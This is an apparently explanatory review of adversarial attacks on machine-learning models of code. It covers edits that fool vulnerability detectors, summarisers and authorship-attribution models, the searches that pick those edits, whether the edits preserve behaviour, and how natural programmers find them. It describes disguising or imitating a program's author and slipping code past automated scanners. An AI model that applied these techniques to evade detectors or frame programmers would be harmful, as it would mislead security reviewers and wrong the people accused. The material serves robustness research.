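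An experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues supports the idea that search matters. Seven of their eight edits contain a blank, such as the text that a print statement displays. They filled each blank either at random or with the word that was most harmful according to the model's gradient. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words in a predicted method name match those in the real one. On unedited code, code2seq scored 41.4. Adding a print statement with random text lowered the score by 3.8 points, and choosing the text with the gradient lowered it by 10.2. For a try-catch block, the drop was 1.4 points with random text and 7.8 with the gradient.

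But the gradient chose only the words. The one purely structural edit, which had no blank to fill, unrolled a while loop by writing out one round of it separately. This lowered code2seq's score by only 0.4 points and didn't lower the score of the model that reads tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a better search makes insertions more harmful, largely because it finds harmful words to insert. It doesn't show that a better search makes rewrites such as swapping loops more harmful.

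A search can also choose which edits to combine. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues used random words but chose the most harmful of the eight edits for each program, code2seq's score fell from 41.4 to 29.5. It fell to 24.4 when they chose the most harmful of ten random sequences of five edits. Unrolling a loop did almost nothing by itself, but it added to the damage when they combined it with other edits.

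Vahdat Pour and colleagues' search chooses among edited programs in a different way. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, for instance by adding noise to its weights, and scores a piece of code by the share of copies that disagree with the original model about it:

mutation score = (number of altered copies that give a different answer) / (number of altered copies)

If 30 of 100 copies disagree, the score is 0.3. A high score suggests that another edit might change the model's answer. The search carries the highest-scoring programs over to the next round and edits the others again. Unlike ALERT's genetic search, which combines lists of names, this search doesn't use crossover, because joining parts of two edited programs would often produce code that doesn't compile.

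So StyleTransfer took its edits from these papers but left out their searches. Both searches need access to the model's internals, and Du and colleagues compared only black-box attacks. A black-box attacker can still use the model's answers to choose structural edits. GraphCodeAttack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023), submits sample programs to the victim model and looks for patterns in their syntax trees that influence its answers. A second model then turns the chosen patterns into code, which GraphCodeAttack inserts as dead code.

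The edits themselves may also be weak against some models. Du and colleagues suspect that clone detectors resist StyleTransfer because their training data contains many pairs of programs that differ in the same ways, with added, deleted or reordered statements. This is plausible for clone detection, where StyleTransfer's success rate was below 1% for all three victim models, but less convincing for vulnerability detection, where it was between 9% and 26%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same eight edits with a search guided by the victim's confidence scores.

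### When a language model does the restyling

"Style transfer" also has an older meaning in research on English, where a model rewrites a sentence in a different style, for example more formally. Applied to code, it means that a language model rewrites a program in a given style to make it easier to read or maintain, and no victim model is involved. StyleTransfer, by contrast, applies a fixed list of edits, which a tool like JavaTransformer can make using ordinary rules without machine learning.

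Munson, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Out of style*, built a benchmark for the learned kind and found that the models of the time were bad at it. The tasks include turning Python loops into list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), correcting the capitalisation of variable names, and moving duplicated code into a shared method. For most tasks, they took well-styled programs, removed the style automatically and asked the model to restore it. This works because removing style is easier to automate than adding it. For example, any list comprehension can be turned into a loop, but only some loops can be turned into list comprehensions.

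They tested StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) and Code Llama (34 billion) with one worked example in the prompt, and fine-tuned the small version of CodeT5. The table shows the share of programs in which the model made the right changes and no others, and produced code that passed its tests.

| Task | StarCoder | Code Llama | CodeT5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| List comprehensions (Python) | 36% | 41% | 55% |
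| Decorators, short labels that modify a function (Python) | 26% | 23% | 0% |
| Annotations, a similar kind of label (Java) | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Capitalisation of names (Python) | 29% | 32% | 12% |
| Capitalisation of names (Java) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Documentation (Python) | 83% | 13% | 12% |
| Shared methods for duplicated code (Java) | 0% | 0% | 2% |

These are historical results for open models from 2023 and earlier, and they can't be carried over to the models of 2026.

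Tests alone would have missed most of the failures, because a model can pass them by returning the program unchanged. Code Llama's programs passed the tests in 72% of the Java capitalisation cases, but none of its edits were fully correct. Munson and colleagues therefore compared the lines the model added and removed with those it should have added and removed. In one example, Code Llama correctly changed "numofsock" to "numOfSock" but also changed "a" and "b" to "A" and "B", which it had not been asked to do.

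The line-by-line comparison may be too strict in places. In the example Munson and colleagues give for duplicated code, the expected answer calls the new method "extracted_0". A model that chose a more descriptive name could fail even if its program was better. Fine-tuning would have taught CodeT5 names like "extracted_0", which may partly explain why it added the right lines in 47% of those programs and the two larger models did so in none.

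## Do the edits keep the program's behaviour and the right answer?

When a model changes its answer about an edited program, the new answer is a mistake only if the old one is still right. In vulnerability detection, preserving the program's behaviour also preserves the right answer, because a security flaw is part of that behaviour. In authorship attribution, preserving the behaviour and preserving the right answer are separate requirements, because an edit can leave the behaviour unchanged but remove the coding habits anyone would need to recognise the author.

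### The conditions for unchanged behaviour

Each edit is safe only in some programs. These are the conditions in Java, and most of them carry over to C and Python:

| Edit | Keeps the behaviour only if |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | The new name replaces every use of that variable and nothing else, and doesn't clash with another name |
| Turn for into while | Every round of the loop still runs the update step |
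| Exchange two statements | Neither changes anything the other uses, and neither can throw an exception or leave the function |
| Reorder a condition | The order in which the two sides run makes no difference |
| Turn switch into if | Each case ends with a break or return, or the new code copies the fall-through into the next case |
| Flip a boolean | The edit reverses every value the program stores in the variable and every use of it |
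| Add a log statement | Nothing depends on what the program prints |
| Add a try-catch block | Nothing outside the block depends on the exceptions it now catches |
| Add dead code | The new code compiles and can never run |

The loop condition is easy to break. A for loop runs its update step, such as `i++`, after every round, even if a `continue` statement cuts the round short. A simple conversion moves the update to the end of the while loop's body, where `continue` skips it:

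```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}

int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Given the numbers 3, −1 and 4, the first loop adds 3 and 4 and finishes with 7. The second reaches −1, jumps back to the top with `i` still at 1, and never ends. A correct conversion would put another `i++` before the `continue`.

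Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, consider loop conversion riskier than renaming, swapping operands or adding dead code, because loops often contain the logic that determines the result. Their example turns Python's `for i in range(n)` into a while loop that counts `i` up to `n`. Both versions compute the same total, but `i` ends at `n - 1` in the for loop and at `n` in the while loop, which can change the program's behaviour if a later line uses `i`.

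Reordering a condition can change a program's behaviour. For example, `if (in.nextInt() < in.nextInt())` reads two numbers and tests whether the first is smaller. Swapping the sides and reversing the operator gives `if (in.nextInt() > in.nextInt())`. Java still reads the numbers from left to right, so for the input 2 and 5, the original condition is true and the new one is false.

Some conditions also prevent a crash. In `user != null && user.isAdmin()`, Java skips the right side when the left side is false, which programmers call short-circuiting. If the sides are swapped, the program calls `isAdmin()` even when `user` is null, and throws an exception. Changing `a.equals(b)` to `b.equals(a)` can cause a similar problem, because `a.equals(b)` throws an exception if `a` is null but normally returns false if only `b` is null.

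Even published edit rules can change a program's behaviour by mistake. Dipongkor and colleagues list a rule for their authorship experiments that turns `a < b` into `!(a > b)`. If `a` and `b` are equal, the original is false and the new version is true. The rule should have used `>=`, but even that would give a different result for floating-point numbers if either value were NaN, the special value for an undefined result.

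Whether adding a log line or a try-catch block changes a program's behaviour depends on what counts as behaviour. The Google Code Jam contest judged programs by their printed output, so a solution that also printed "log" would fail. The same line is harmless in a function where only the return value matters. A try-catch block can do more damage. Suppose `save(x)` fails because the disk is full. The original function passes the exception to its caller, which may warn the user or try again. The edited function prints the error and continues, so the caller gets no signal that the data wasn't saved.

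### When researchers checked published edits by hand

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) report in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* that such errors are common in published tools. They needed edits that reliably preserved behaviour because they wanted to improve vulnerability detectors by combining their predictions on several equivalent versions of a function. They found 94 different edits in 28 publications. Nineteen of the publications shared their code, seven of these covered C or C++, and four of the seven offered more than one edit. The four were *NatGen*, *RoPGen*, a 2023 study of vulnerability detectors by Risse and Böhme, and the attack in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* by Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019).

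Together, the four tools provided 39 edits that Hort and colleagues could apply to Devign, the C functions behind the CodeXGLUE vulnerability benchmark. They read up to 20 edited functions for each edit and rejected the edit if it had changed the behaviour of any of them. This left 16 of the 39 edits, none of them from *NatGen*.

Some failures were edge cases the original developers hadn't considered. For instance, Devign functions can contain assembly code, which *RoPGen*'s renaming tool didn't allow for. Another edit moved a loop counter's declaration into the loop, changing `for (i = 0; ...)` to `for (int i = 0; ...)`. When a second loop used the same counter, the variable was no longer declared there.

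Other edits were hard to reuse for reasons unrelated to correctness. Some work on whole files, for example by adding imports, but Devign contains single functions. Some of Quiring and colleagues' edits need a second file that shows the style to imitate.

The figure of 16 out of 39 counts edits, and the share of edited functions that broke could be much smaller than the share of edits that failed. An edit that breaks one function in 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 random functions. It also has a 36% chance of passing, so some of the 16 that passed may be faulty too. The failures don't show that the original experiments contained as many errors, because short contest programs are simpler than the systems code in Devign. Hort and colleagues didn't check StyleTransfer's edits either. Rabin and colleagues' Java tool was among the 28 publications, but it doesn't work on C.

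The voting scheme also failed. VulBERTa, one of the two detectors, classified 64.71% of the original functions correctly, but a majority vote across the original and edited versions was correct only about 51% of the time. The 16 edits changed the detectors' answers in 49% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses disagree. That rate is oddly high for edits that mostly touched spacing, comments and dead code. Something common to all the edited files, such as the way the tools wrote them out, might explain part of it.

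### Parsing, compiling, testing and proving

The weakest common check is to parse the edited code, which confirms only that it follows the language's grammar. A compiler also checks that every variable exists and has a suitable type. Tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. The table shows how these checks would handle four faulty edits.

| Faulty edit | Parser | Compiler | Tests |
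|---|---|---|---|
| A loop uses a counter that exists only in another loop | Misses it | Catches it | The program can't run |
| `continue` skips the update step | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if an input reaches the `continue` |
| A null check comes after the call it should protect | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if an input is null |
| An array of 1,000 characters replaces a string of any length | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it if an input is too long |

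*NatGVD* (2025) attacks vulnerability detectors that represent code as graphs. All of its edited Devign files compiled. Two of the authors then compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals by eye and judged every pair equivalent. If they overlooked nothing, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, but they were checking their own work. The borrowed edits did much worse on the same dataset, perhaps because the *NatGVD* edits were made for it.

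*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called STRIKE. It parses every edited program and checks the order of dependent statements, but runs programs for only one of its three tasks.

Similarity to the original is poor evidence of equivalence, although researchers often report it as a sign of quality. Maveli and colleagues assembled equivalent and non-equivalent pairs of Python functions. Many of the non-equivalent pairs differed in a single operator, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The researchers ranked the pairs by various similarity scores and measured average precision, which is 100% when every equivalent pair ranks above every non-equivalent one. BLEU reached 48.46%, and CodeBERTScore, which compares vectors from a model like CodeBERT, reached 47.45%. A random ranking would get about 42%. Many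 one-character changes that break a program probably scored higher than harmless edits that change more of its text.

Running the code is far more informative. Quiring and colleagues ran their edited contest programs on the contest's test files, and the output never changed, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the programs are equivalent. For example, one of their edits replaces a C++ string, which can grow as needed, with an array of 1,000 characters. The tests passed because no input was long enough to overflow the array.

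Dipongkor and colleagues had more trouble keeping the programs' behaviour unchanged, because they used a language model to make the edits. They took 4,072 solutions to exercises on the website LeetCode and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 version of GPT-4, to edit each one in 28 ways, which gave 114,016 programs. When they submitted these to LeetCode, only 47,716 (41.85%) passed the site's tests. They then used a parser to confirm that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other, which left 35,498. Without these checks, more than two-thirds of the programs in the experiment would have been broken or wrongly edited.

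Some of the rejected programs may still have had correct logic. For example, one prompt asked GPT-4o to swap the order of a function's parameters. LeetCode passes arguments to the main function in a fixed order, so it would reject a swap in that function even if GPT-4o had updated the rest of the program correctly.

Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, whereas a proof covers every possible input. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, but a researcher could still prove that a particular editing rule is correct. For example, the rule might allow a for loop to become a while loop if its body contains no `continue` and its counter stays local. A tool would then apply the rule only where it could confirm both conditions. The proof would need an exact mathematical description of the programming language, which takes a lot of work to write for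 a language as intricate as C.

None of these attacks comes with such proofs. Li and colleagues, who developed *RoPGen*, write that they don't know how to prove their edits sound. Hort and colleagues call for a shared collection of edits with proofs.

A small change in behaviour can also change the right answer. Applying the string-to-array edit to a safe function in a vulnerability benchmark could make the function overflow its array, a classic security flaw. A detector that changed its answer to "vulnerable" would be correct, but the attack would count as a success.

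### Summaries that depend on names

In code summarisation, the right answer can change even if the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a function takes a list called `overdue` and returns its length, and the reference description is "Returns the number of overdue accounts". The word "overdue" appears only in the list's name, so an attack that renames the list to `items` removes it from the code. The model now writes "Gets the length of the list". This accurately describes the edited code, but it shares no sequence of four words with the reference, so it gets a BLEU score of 0 and the attack counts as a success.

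If the function itself compared each account's due date with today's date, however, the code would still show that the accounts were overdue, and a model that missed this would have relied too heavily on the name. Whether a changed summary is a mistake therefore depends on whether the edited code still contains the information in the reference.

A BLEU score can't distinguish these cases. Duan and colleagues, like earlier researchers, keep the same reference summary after the edit. That reference was already a loose standard, since their three victim models averaged 18.75 to 20.40 out of 100 on unedited code. It would be fairer to ask programmers whether the new summary fits the edited function, or to have them write a new reference for it.

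### Authorship attribution, where style is the evidence

The problem is most serious in authorship attribution, because the model is supposed to use style. Quiring and colleagues collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 contestants in the 2017 Code Jam, who all solved the same eight problems. They attacked two attribution methods of the time. Before the attack, one method, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), identified the right author for 90.4% of the programs, and the other, an LSTM, did so for 88.4%. Both designs are much older than the language models of 2026.

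The attack used 36 kinds of edit. Some changed loops or declarations, others replaced one library function with another, and a few copied names and type definitions from the author being imitated. Many edits affect the attribution model's answer only in combination, so the attack chose them with Monte-Carlo tree search. Each point in the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is an edit. The search tries sequences of up to five edits from a promising point, gets the model's scores for the results, and passes the scores back up the tree. It then applies whichever first edit has the best average score and starts again from there.

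The attack hid the real author in 99% of cases, usually by changing fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74 lines. Imitating a particular person was harder. Among 20 randomly chosen programmers, the attack made one person's program look like another's in 77.3% of attempts against the random forest and 81.3% against the LSTM. One successful imitation took four edits: a new type name, a while loop in place of a for loop, a moved variable declaration, and C's `printf` in place of C++'s `cout`.

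The attacker in these trials had two other programs by the person being imitated. Without them, the success rates were 71.2% and 69.1%. The researchers also attacked the random forest without access to its scores, by training a substitute model on separate programs and attacking that instead. This worked in 52% of attempts.

Li and colleagues developed a faster attack in 2022. It compares the program with the target author's code across *RoPGen*'s 23 style attributes and changes the attributes that differ. If the goal is to hide the original author rather than imitate a specific person, the attack uses the other author expected to be most misleading as its target. It doesn't query the model while editing, so it takes about 1.5 seconds per program, compared with 2,417 for the tree search.

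To defend against such attacks, *RoPGen* rewrites each training program in the style of every other author but keeps the real author as the right answer. It also trains parts of the network separately on programs with smaller changes. The table shows how often the new attack succeeded before and after this training. DL-CAIS uses a program's words and symbols, and PbNN builds on code2vec.

| Model and programs | Hiding, before | Hiding, after | Imitation, before | Imitation, after |
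|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam C++ | 94.8% | 15.0% | 43.9% | 3.4% |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub C | 75.0% | 12.4% | 24.3% | 1.3% |
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam Java | 66.3% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub Java | 45.0% | 4.2% | 45.1% | 0.3% |
| PbNN, Code Jam C++ | 95.0% | 35.0% | 36.8% | 6.3% |
| PbNN, GitHub C | 42.7% | 11.6% | 18.4% | 7.2% |
| PbNN, Code Jam Java | 60.3% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 0.6% |
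| PbNN, GitHub Java | 64.5% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 18.0% |

The training helped less against the tree search, which still hid authors from DL-CAIS on the C++ contest programs 58.3% of the time, down from 87.7%. It also lowered PbNN's accuracy on unedited programs by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while raising DL-CAIS's by 2.6. When DL-CAIS was trained without the restyled programs, the hiding attack succeeded 65.0% of the time instead of 15.0%, so most of the protection came from those programs.

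The 2025 experiments by Dipongkor and colleagues used newer models and weaker attacks. They fine-tuned seven language models to recognise 198 LeetCode authors and tested them on the 35,498 programs that had passed every check. Each program contained one kind of edit, chosen without searching for one that would fool the model. The attacks succeeded in 15.72% to 28.74% of cases against six of the models and in 56.57% against Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly fine-tune. Against PbNN, the older baseline, they succeeded in 42.18%. These rates are well below the 99% from 2019, but they don't show how the same models would fare against a tree search.

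### A threat, or a different question?

If Alice writes a program and then disguises it as Bob's, the right answer is still Alice, because the disguise doesn't change who wrote it. These results can be read as a security problem, since someone who writes malware could use the attack to frame another programmer, and an investigator who trusted the model would accuse the wrong person. Quiring and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested are unsuitable for practical use. The same weakness can also protect people, such as a programmer who wants to publish code anonymously.

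The other reading is that the edit changes the correct answer. A model has only the code's text to work from, so in practice it identifies whose habits the code shows. If the disguise is good enough, those habits are Bob's, and a human expert would also name him. This differs from a vulnerability detector changing its answer because of a new variable name, which has no bearing on whether the code is vulnerable. GPT-4o's edits are harder to judge because, as Dipongkor and colleagues acknowledge, part of the resulting style may be GPT-4o's own.

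The number of edits helps decide between the two readings. Li and colleagues limited the tree search to three edits per program in their main experiments, to preserve the author's main style. They put no such limit on their own attack, which changes every attribute that differs. Against DL-CAIS on the C++ contest programs, the search hid the author in 45.2% of cases with a limit of one edit, 87.7% with three and 90.5% with five. One edit is unlikely to erase a person's style, so a model that fails after one edit was probably relying on too few clues. Imitation with a single edit worked in only 5.8% of cases, which makes sense if looking like a specific person requires copying several habits.

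*RoPGen*'s results also suggest that the disguises were incomplete. After training, DL-CAIS still named the right author for 85% of the disguised C++ contest programs it had classified correctly before the edit. The edited code must have contained enough evidence to identify the author in most cases, which the model had failed to use before training. For the remaining 15%, nobody knows whether the model missed the evidence or the attack had removed it.

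The same doubt applies to renaming, since the names people choose are part of their style. ALERT's success rate in authorship attribution may include files in which the names were the best evidence of who wrote them. The rate is a fair measure of how easily someone could evade the model, but averaging it with ALERT's results for vulnerability detection, where names don't affect the right answer, would combine two different kinds of failure.

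## Do programmers find the edits natural?

Programmers accept most renamings and small changes to expressions, but they often object when an edit restructures whole statements. Studies disagree on how natural ALERT's names look. Raters in Yang and colleagues' user study gave them an average of nearly 4 out of 5, whereas in 2025 Mu and colleagues reported an average of about 2.

### Why naturalness might matter

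In their argument from code review, Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 21.7% for Eclipse and Mozilla patches rejected over names or conventions, but the figure in the original study is lower. For *Writing Acceptable Patches*, Tao, Han and Kim (2014) read the review comments on 300 rejected patches and sorted the reasons for rejection into 12 kinds. Bad naming made up 6.3% of the reasons and breaches of coding style 9.7%, or 16.0% together. The total reaches 21.7% only if it includes missing documentation, at 5.7%. These percentages are also shares of reasons, not of patches, and one patch could have several.

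A bad name was rarely the main reason for rejecting a patch. The 246 Eclipse and Mozilla developers surveyed by Tao and colleagues rated naming and style as less decisive than compilation errors, failed tests or new bugs. After a rejection, the writer often had to fix the patch and resubmit it. An attacker could do the same, but a more sensible name might no longer mislead the model.

Other findings in the same survey support the argument for naturalness. Developers said bad names were fairly easy to judge, so even a hurried reviewer might catch one. Unnecessary changes made up 11.9% of the reasons for rejection, almost twice the share for bad names. StyleTransfer's insertions, such as an `if (false)` block or a stray log line, would be obvious examples, so reviewers may be more likely to reject them than odd names.

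More recent figures come from code written by AI agents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines why projects rejected security fixes proposed by AI agents. Style or formatting accounted for 3.7% of the rejections, and most of the proposals failed without feedback or after a period of inactivity. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 600 rejected proposals from coding agents, 38% of which had received no meaningful response from a human reviewer. These figures show that a lot of submitted code goes unread, but not that unread code gets merged, because the projects rejected these proposals.

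The argument from code review doesn't apply when nobody reads the code. If a website checks uploaded programs only with an automated scanner, someone uploading malware has to mislead only the scanner, and MHM's strange names would be good enough. The argument also doesn't apply to tests of a model. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a test for coding agents with 14 kinds of edit. Some are routine refactorings, while others, such as dead code, are deliberately unnatural and meant to stress the agent.

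Another reason to prefer natural edits is that they resemble the code a tool will be used on. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* that tests should use the kinds of variation that programmers produce. A repair tool that fails when "data" becomes "d" will fail often in ordinary use, while one that fails only when a variable is called "b5saeqw1" will rarely cause trouble.

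### Four raters and 100 short functions

In a user study, Yang and colleagues compared the names chosen by ALERT, MHM and MHM-NS, the version of MHM that uses ALERT's lists of names. In the vulnerability-detection data, all three attacks had succeeded on 196 C functions with at most 200 tokens and at least one variable that all three had renamed. They sampled 100 of these functions for the study.

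Four programmers, each with at least four years' experience, rated 300 pairs of functions. None of them was an author of the paper. Each pair consisted of an original function and one attack's version of it, with the changed names highlighted. The raters didn't know which attack had produced which version. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" on a scale from 1 to 5.

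ALERT averaged 3.95, and MHM-NS scored slightly lower. The paper gives ordinary MHM's average as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results without explaining the difference, so it is best to cite both. With either figure, MHM is about two points behind ALERT, and all four raters scored MHM lower. The small difference between ALERT and MHM-NS suggests the high ratings come mainly from the lists of names and ALERT's search adds little.

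Four raters are enough to show a gap this wide on these functions, but too few to establish how programmers in general would rate them. Yang and colleagues call their sample statistically representative, but that describes only the functions. The functions were also unusual because they were short and all three attacks had succeeded on them.

Highlighting the changes also limits the study. A rater might see "buffer" and "queue" marked side by side, but a code reviewer would see only "queue" and have to notice without help that something was wrong. Highlighting may have made the raters harsher by drawing their attention to names they would otherwise have skimmed, but it may also have made them more generous, because they could see from the original name what the new one was supposed to mean. The study didn't include names that programmers had chosen themselves, so there is no normal score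 to compare with 3.95. The results support the claim that ALERT's names look better than MHM's, but they don't show how many of ALERT's functions would pass a code review.

### Much lower scores in 2025

Mu and colleagues collected more than 50,000 successful renaming attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. They asked GPT-4 to score each one from 1 to 5, based on how well the new names matched their role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen them. ALERT averaged 1.94 and MHM 1.16. Beam-Attack, a newer method, did best of the four attacks they compared, but averaged only 2.33.

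Their claim that over 80% of such examples are detectable is based on these scores, and it counts a 1 or 2 as unnatural. For ALERT, 70% to 96% of examples scored 1 or 2, depending on the victim model and the task. GPT-4 gave a 2 to one example in which an attack changed "swapBlank" to "swapBlace" and the method name "copy" to "create".

Mu and colleagues also asked six programmers with at least three years' experience to rate the test examples, to check whether people would agree with GPT-4. The programmers gave the same score as GPT-4 86% of the time for MHM but only 49% of the time for ALERT, though their ALERT scores were within one point of GPT-4's 90% of the time. Even if every disagreement had favoured ALERT, with 41% of the scores one point higher than GPT-4's and 10% a full four points higher, the programmers' average would have been 0.81 above GPT-4's, at about 2.8. That is still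 more than a point below the 3.95 of 2022.

Differences in method may explain part of the gap. GPT-4's instructions described the edited code as adversarial, which may have led it to give lower scores. Mu and colleagues also didn't limit their examples to functions of 200 tokens. Each function received one overall score, so a single bad name could lower the score even if the other names were fine.

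Mu and colleagues also measured how unedited code scores, a baseline the earlier study lacks. They trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scoring and ran it on 1,000 unedited functions from each of the three tasks. Unedited code often fell short of full marks, with more than 60% of the functions scoring 4 or lower. But only 4% to 9% scored 2 or lower, while most of ALERT's examples did.

Both studies rank ALERT's names above MHM's, so that result looks solid. It is much more doubtful that ALERT's names are natural in absolute terms, and the average of 3.95 should be quoted only with the later scores.

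### What developers mean by "natural"

Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers with six to 22 years' experience, and three were unsure what "naturalness" meant for a code edit. The researchers sorted the developers' answers into 20 themes, then combined these into four groups: coding convention, readability, appropriateness and use of computing resources. All four developers considered convention and readability important. Only one mentioned the other two groups, so the researchers dropped them.

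This led to two criteria. An edit is unnatural if it makes the original code harder to read or breaks its conventions. Both criteria compare the code before and after the edit, so an edit to a badly written function can count as natural if it makes the function no worse.

Ten other developers, with one to seven years' experience, then applied the criteria to 1,098 edits. Le-Cong and colleagues had made these edits to the faulty lines in 220 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They used 18 rules from earlier papers and ran the projects' tests to check that the results stayed the same. The raters saw the code before and after each edit, with a short description of the rule, and could look at the surrounding file and project.

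For each edit, five developers rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that it reduced readability and that it broke conventions. Agreeing with either statement, even weakly, counted as a vote for "unnatural". The table lists an edit as natural or unnatural if at least four of the five developers voted that way, and as disputed otherwise.

| Kind of edit | Number | Natural | Unnatural | Disputed |
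|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Changing an expression, such as `i++` to `i = i + 1` | 140 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.7% |
| Restructuring statements, such as `for` to `while` | 104 | 25.0% | 65.4% | 9.6% |
| All edits | 1,098 | 58.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

Some figures differ slightly within the paper because it mixes two versions of the data. In places it reports 1,178 edits of 225 bugs, an unnatural share of 62.4% for restructured statements, and overall shares of 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. These differences don't affect the conclusions. Le-Cong and colleagues published the study in a journal in September 2025.

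The overall result mostly reflects how natural programmers find renaming, which accounts for 78% of the edits. They would have found a set with more restructured statements much less natural.

The developers often disagreed with one another. The vote counts imply that two developers who rated the same edit agreed 68.8% of the time. But because about 65% of all votes were for "natural", they would have agreed 54.4% of the time by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

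κ = (0.688 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Le-Cong and colleagues describe 0.32 as fair and consider it acceptable for such a subjective judgement.

In 227 of the 243 disputed edits, three developers voted "unnatural" and two voted "natural". A simple majority vote would therefore make about 40% of all edits unnatural, twice the share in the table. At least 37% of the renamings would be unnatural, up from 15.9%, though most would still count as natural.

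The developers also spent an average of only 15 to 18 seconds on each edit, which is enough time to form a first impression of a small change but hardly enough to read the rest of the file. Their votes on convention may therefore reflect general Java conventions more than the project's own.

### Why restructured code looks odd

Because structural edits leave names alone, it would be easy to assume that they look more natural than renaming. The developers' votes show that this is wrong for many of them. An edit that changes the structure of a program often has to change several other things to keep the behaviour the same, and the result can be harder to follow. One of the rules in the study swaps the two halves of an if statement and negates its condition. This is what it does to a simple chain of cases:

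```java
/* Before */
if (user == null) {
    return "guest";
} else if (user.isAdmin()) {
    return "admin";
} else {
    return "member";
}

/* After */
if (!(user == null)) {
    if (user.isAdmin()) {
        return "admin";
    } else {
        return "member";
    }
} else {
    return "guest";
}
```

The first version is a flat list of three cases. In the second, one if statement is inside another, and the simplest case comes last. Four of the five developers who rated a similar edit to Mockito, a Java testing tool, said it made the code harder to read.

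The study covers only four of StyleTransfer's eight edits. Developers mostly rejected the group that includes loop swaps, switch statements turned into ifs, and exchanged statements. They least disliked the expression group, which includes reordering a condition, such as `a < b` to `b > a`. The other four edits (flipped booleans, log lines, try-catch blocks and dead code) aren't among the study's 18 rules. Le-Cong and colleagues considered one insertion, an unused string variable, but left it out because it wouldn't change the faulty lines. Developers would probably rate dead code worse than a loop swap because it serves no purpose, but the study didn't test this.

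The 65.4% figure combines nine rules, and the paper doesn't give separate results for them, so it doesn't show how natural developers found any single edit. For example, they may have accepted most of the loop swaps and rejected nearly all the reversed if statements.

The renaming group has a similar problem, because it mixes two rules. One replaces names with CodeBERT's suggestions, as ALERT does, and might change "list" to "arr". The other shortens a name to its first letter, so "data" becomes "d". The 15.9% share is therefore not a rating of ALERT's names. The names also weren't chosen to mislead a model. A real attack keeps whichever name lowers the victim model's confidence most, which may be stranger than CodeBERT's average suggestion.

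Even without an attacker, CodeBERT's suggestions varied in quality. In a function that computes a greatest common divisor, it changed "v" to "V", although Java variables normally start with a lower-case letter. Another renaming changed "ctxt" to "context", which arguably made the code clearer.

The user study in *NatGVD* appears to contradict the votes on structural edits. Ten participants with a background in computer science or software engineering looked at the paper's editing rules with an example of each. All ten said the edits were natural and that they wouldn't be surprised to find such code in a project. Four said they wouldn't split a condition or turn a while loop into a for loop themselves, but had seen others do so.

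The two results are compatible because the participants answered different questions. Most programmers would find nothing strange about a short example of a for loop, whereas Le-Cong and colleagues' raters had to decide whether an edit had made a piece of real code worse. The examples in *NatGVD* also don't show how much the attack can change a whole function. Its edits increased the number of lines by an average of 100%, compared with 3.5% for ALERT. They also increased cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of separate paths through the code, by 133%. Splitting a condition, for instance, can require repeating a block of code, and someone reading the finished function would see the repetition even if each rule had looked harmless in a short example.

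Newer attacks still receive favourable human ratings when their developers run the study. For example, twelve evaluators gave high naturalness scores to STRIKE, a 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues that renames variables and restructures code.

### Scoring naturalness automatically

Human ratings are expensive. Le-Cong and colleagues' survey took about 60 hours of work and cost around $800, yet covered fewer edits than an attack may try on a single function. Researchers therefore want a score that a computer can calculate.

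One long-established score is cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of code. The model reads the code one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For code c with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the cross-entropy is

H(c) = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over all n tokens

Here, p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low score means the code was easy to predict. Programmers tend to write simple and repetitive code, so predictable code should look more natural.

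The code `return buffer->offset` has four tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the sum, one with 1/4 adds 2, and one with 1/8 adds 3. The table uses invented probabilities of 1/4 for "buffer", 1/16 for "queue" and 1/1,024 for "zzq9". For simplicity, each name counts as one token, and the other tokens keep the same probabilities whichever name is used.

| Variable name | "return" | The name | "->" | "offset" | Cross-entropy |
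|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| queue | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
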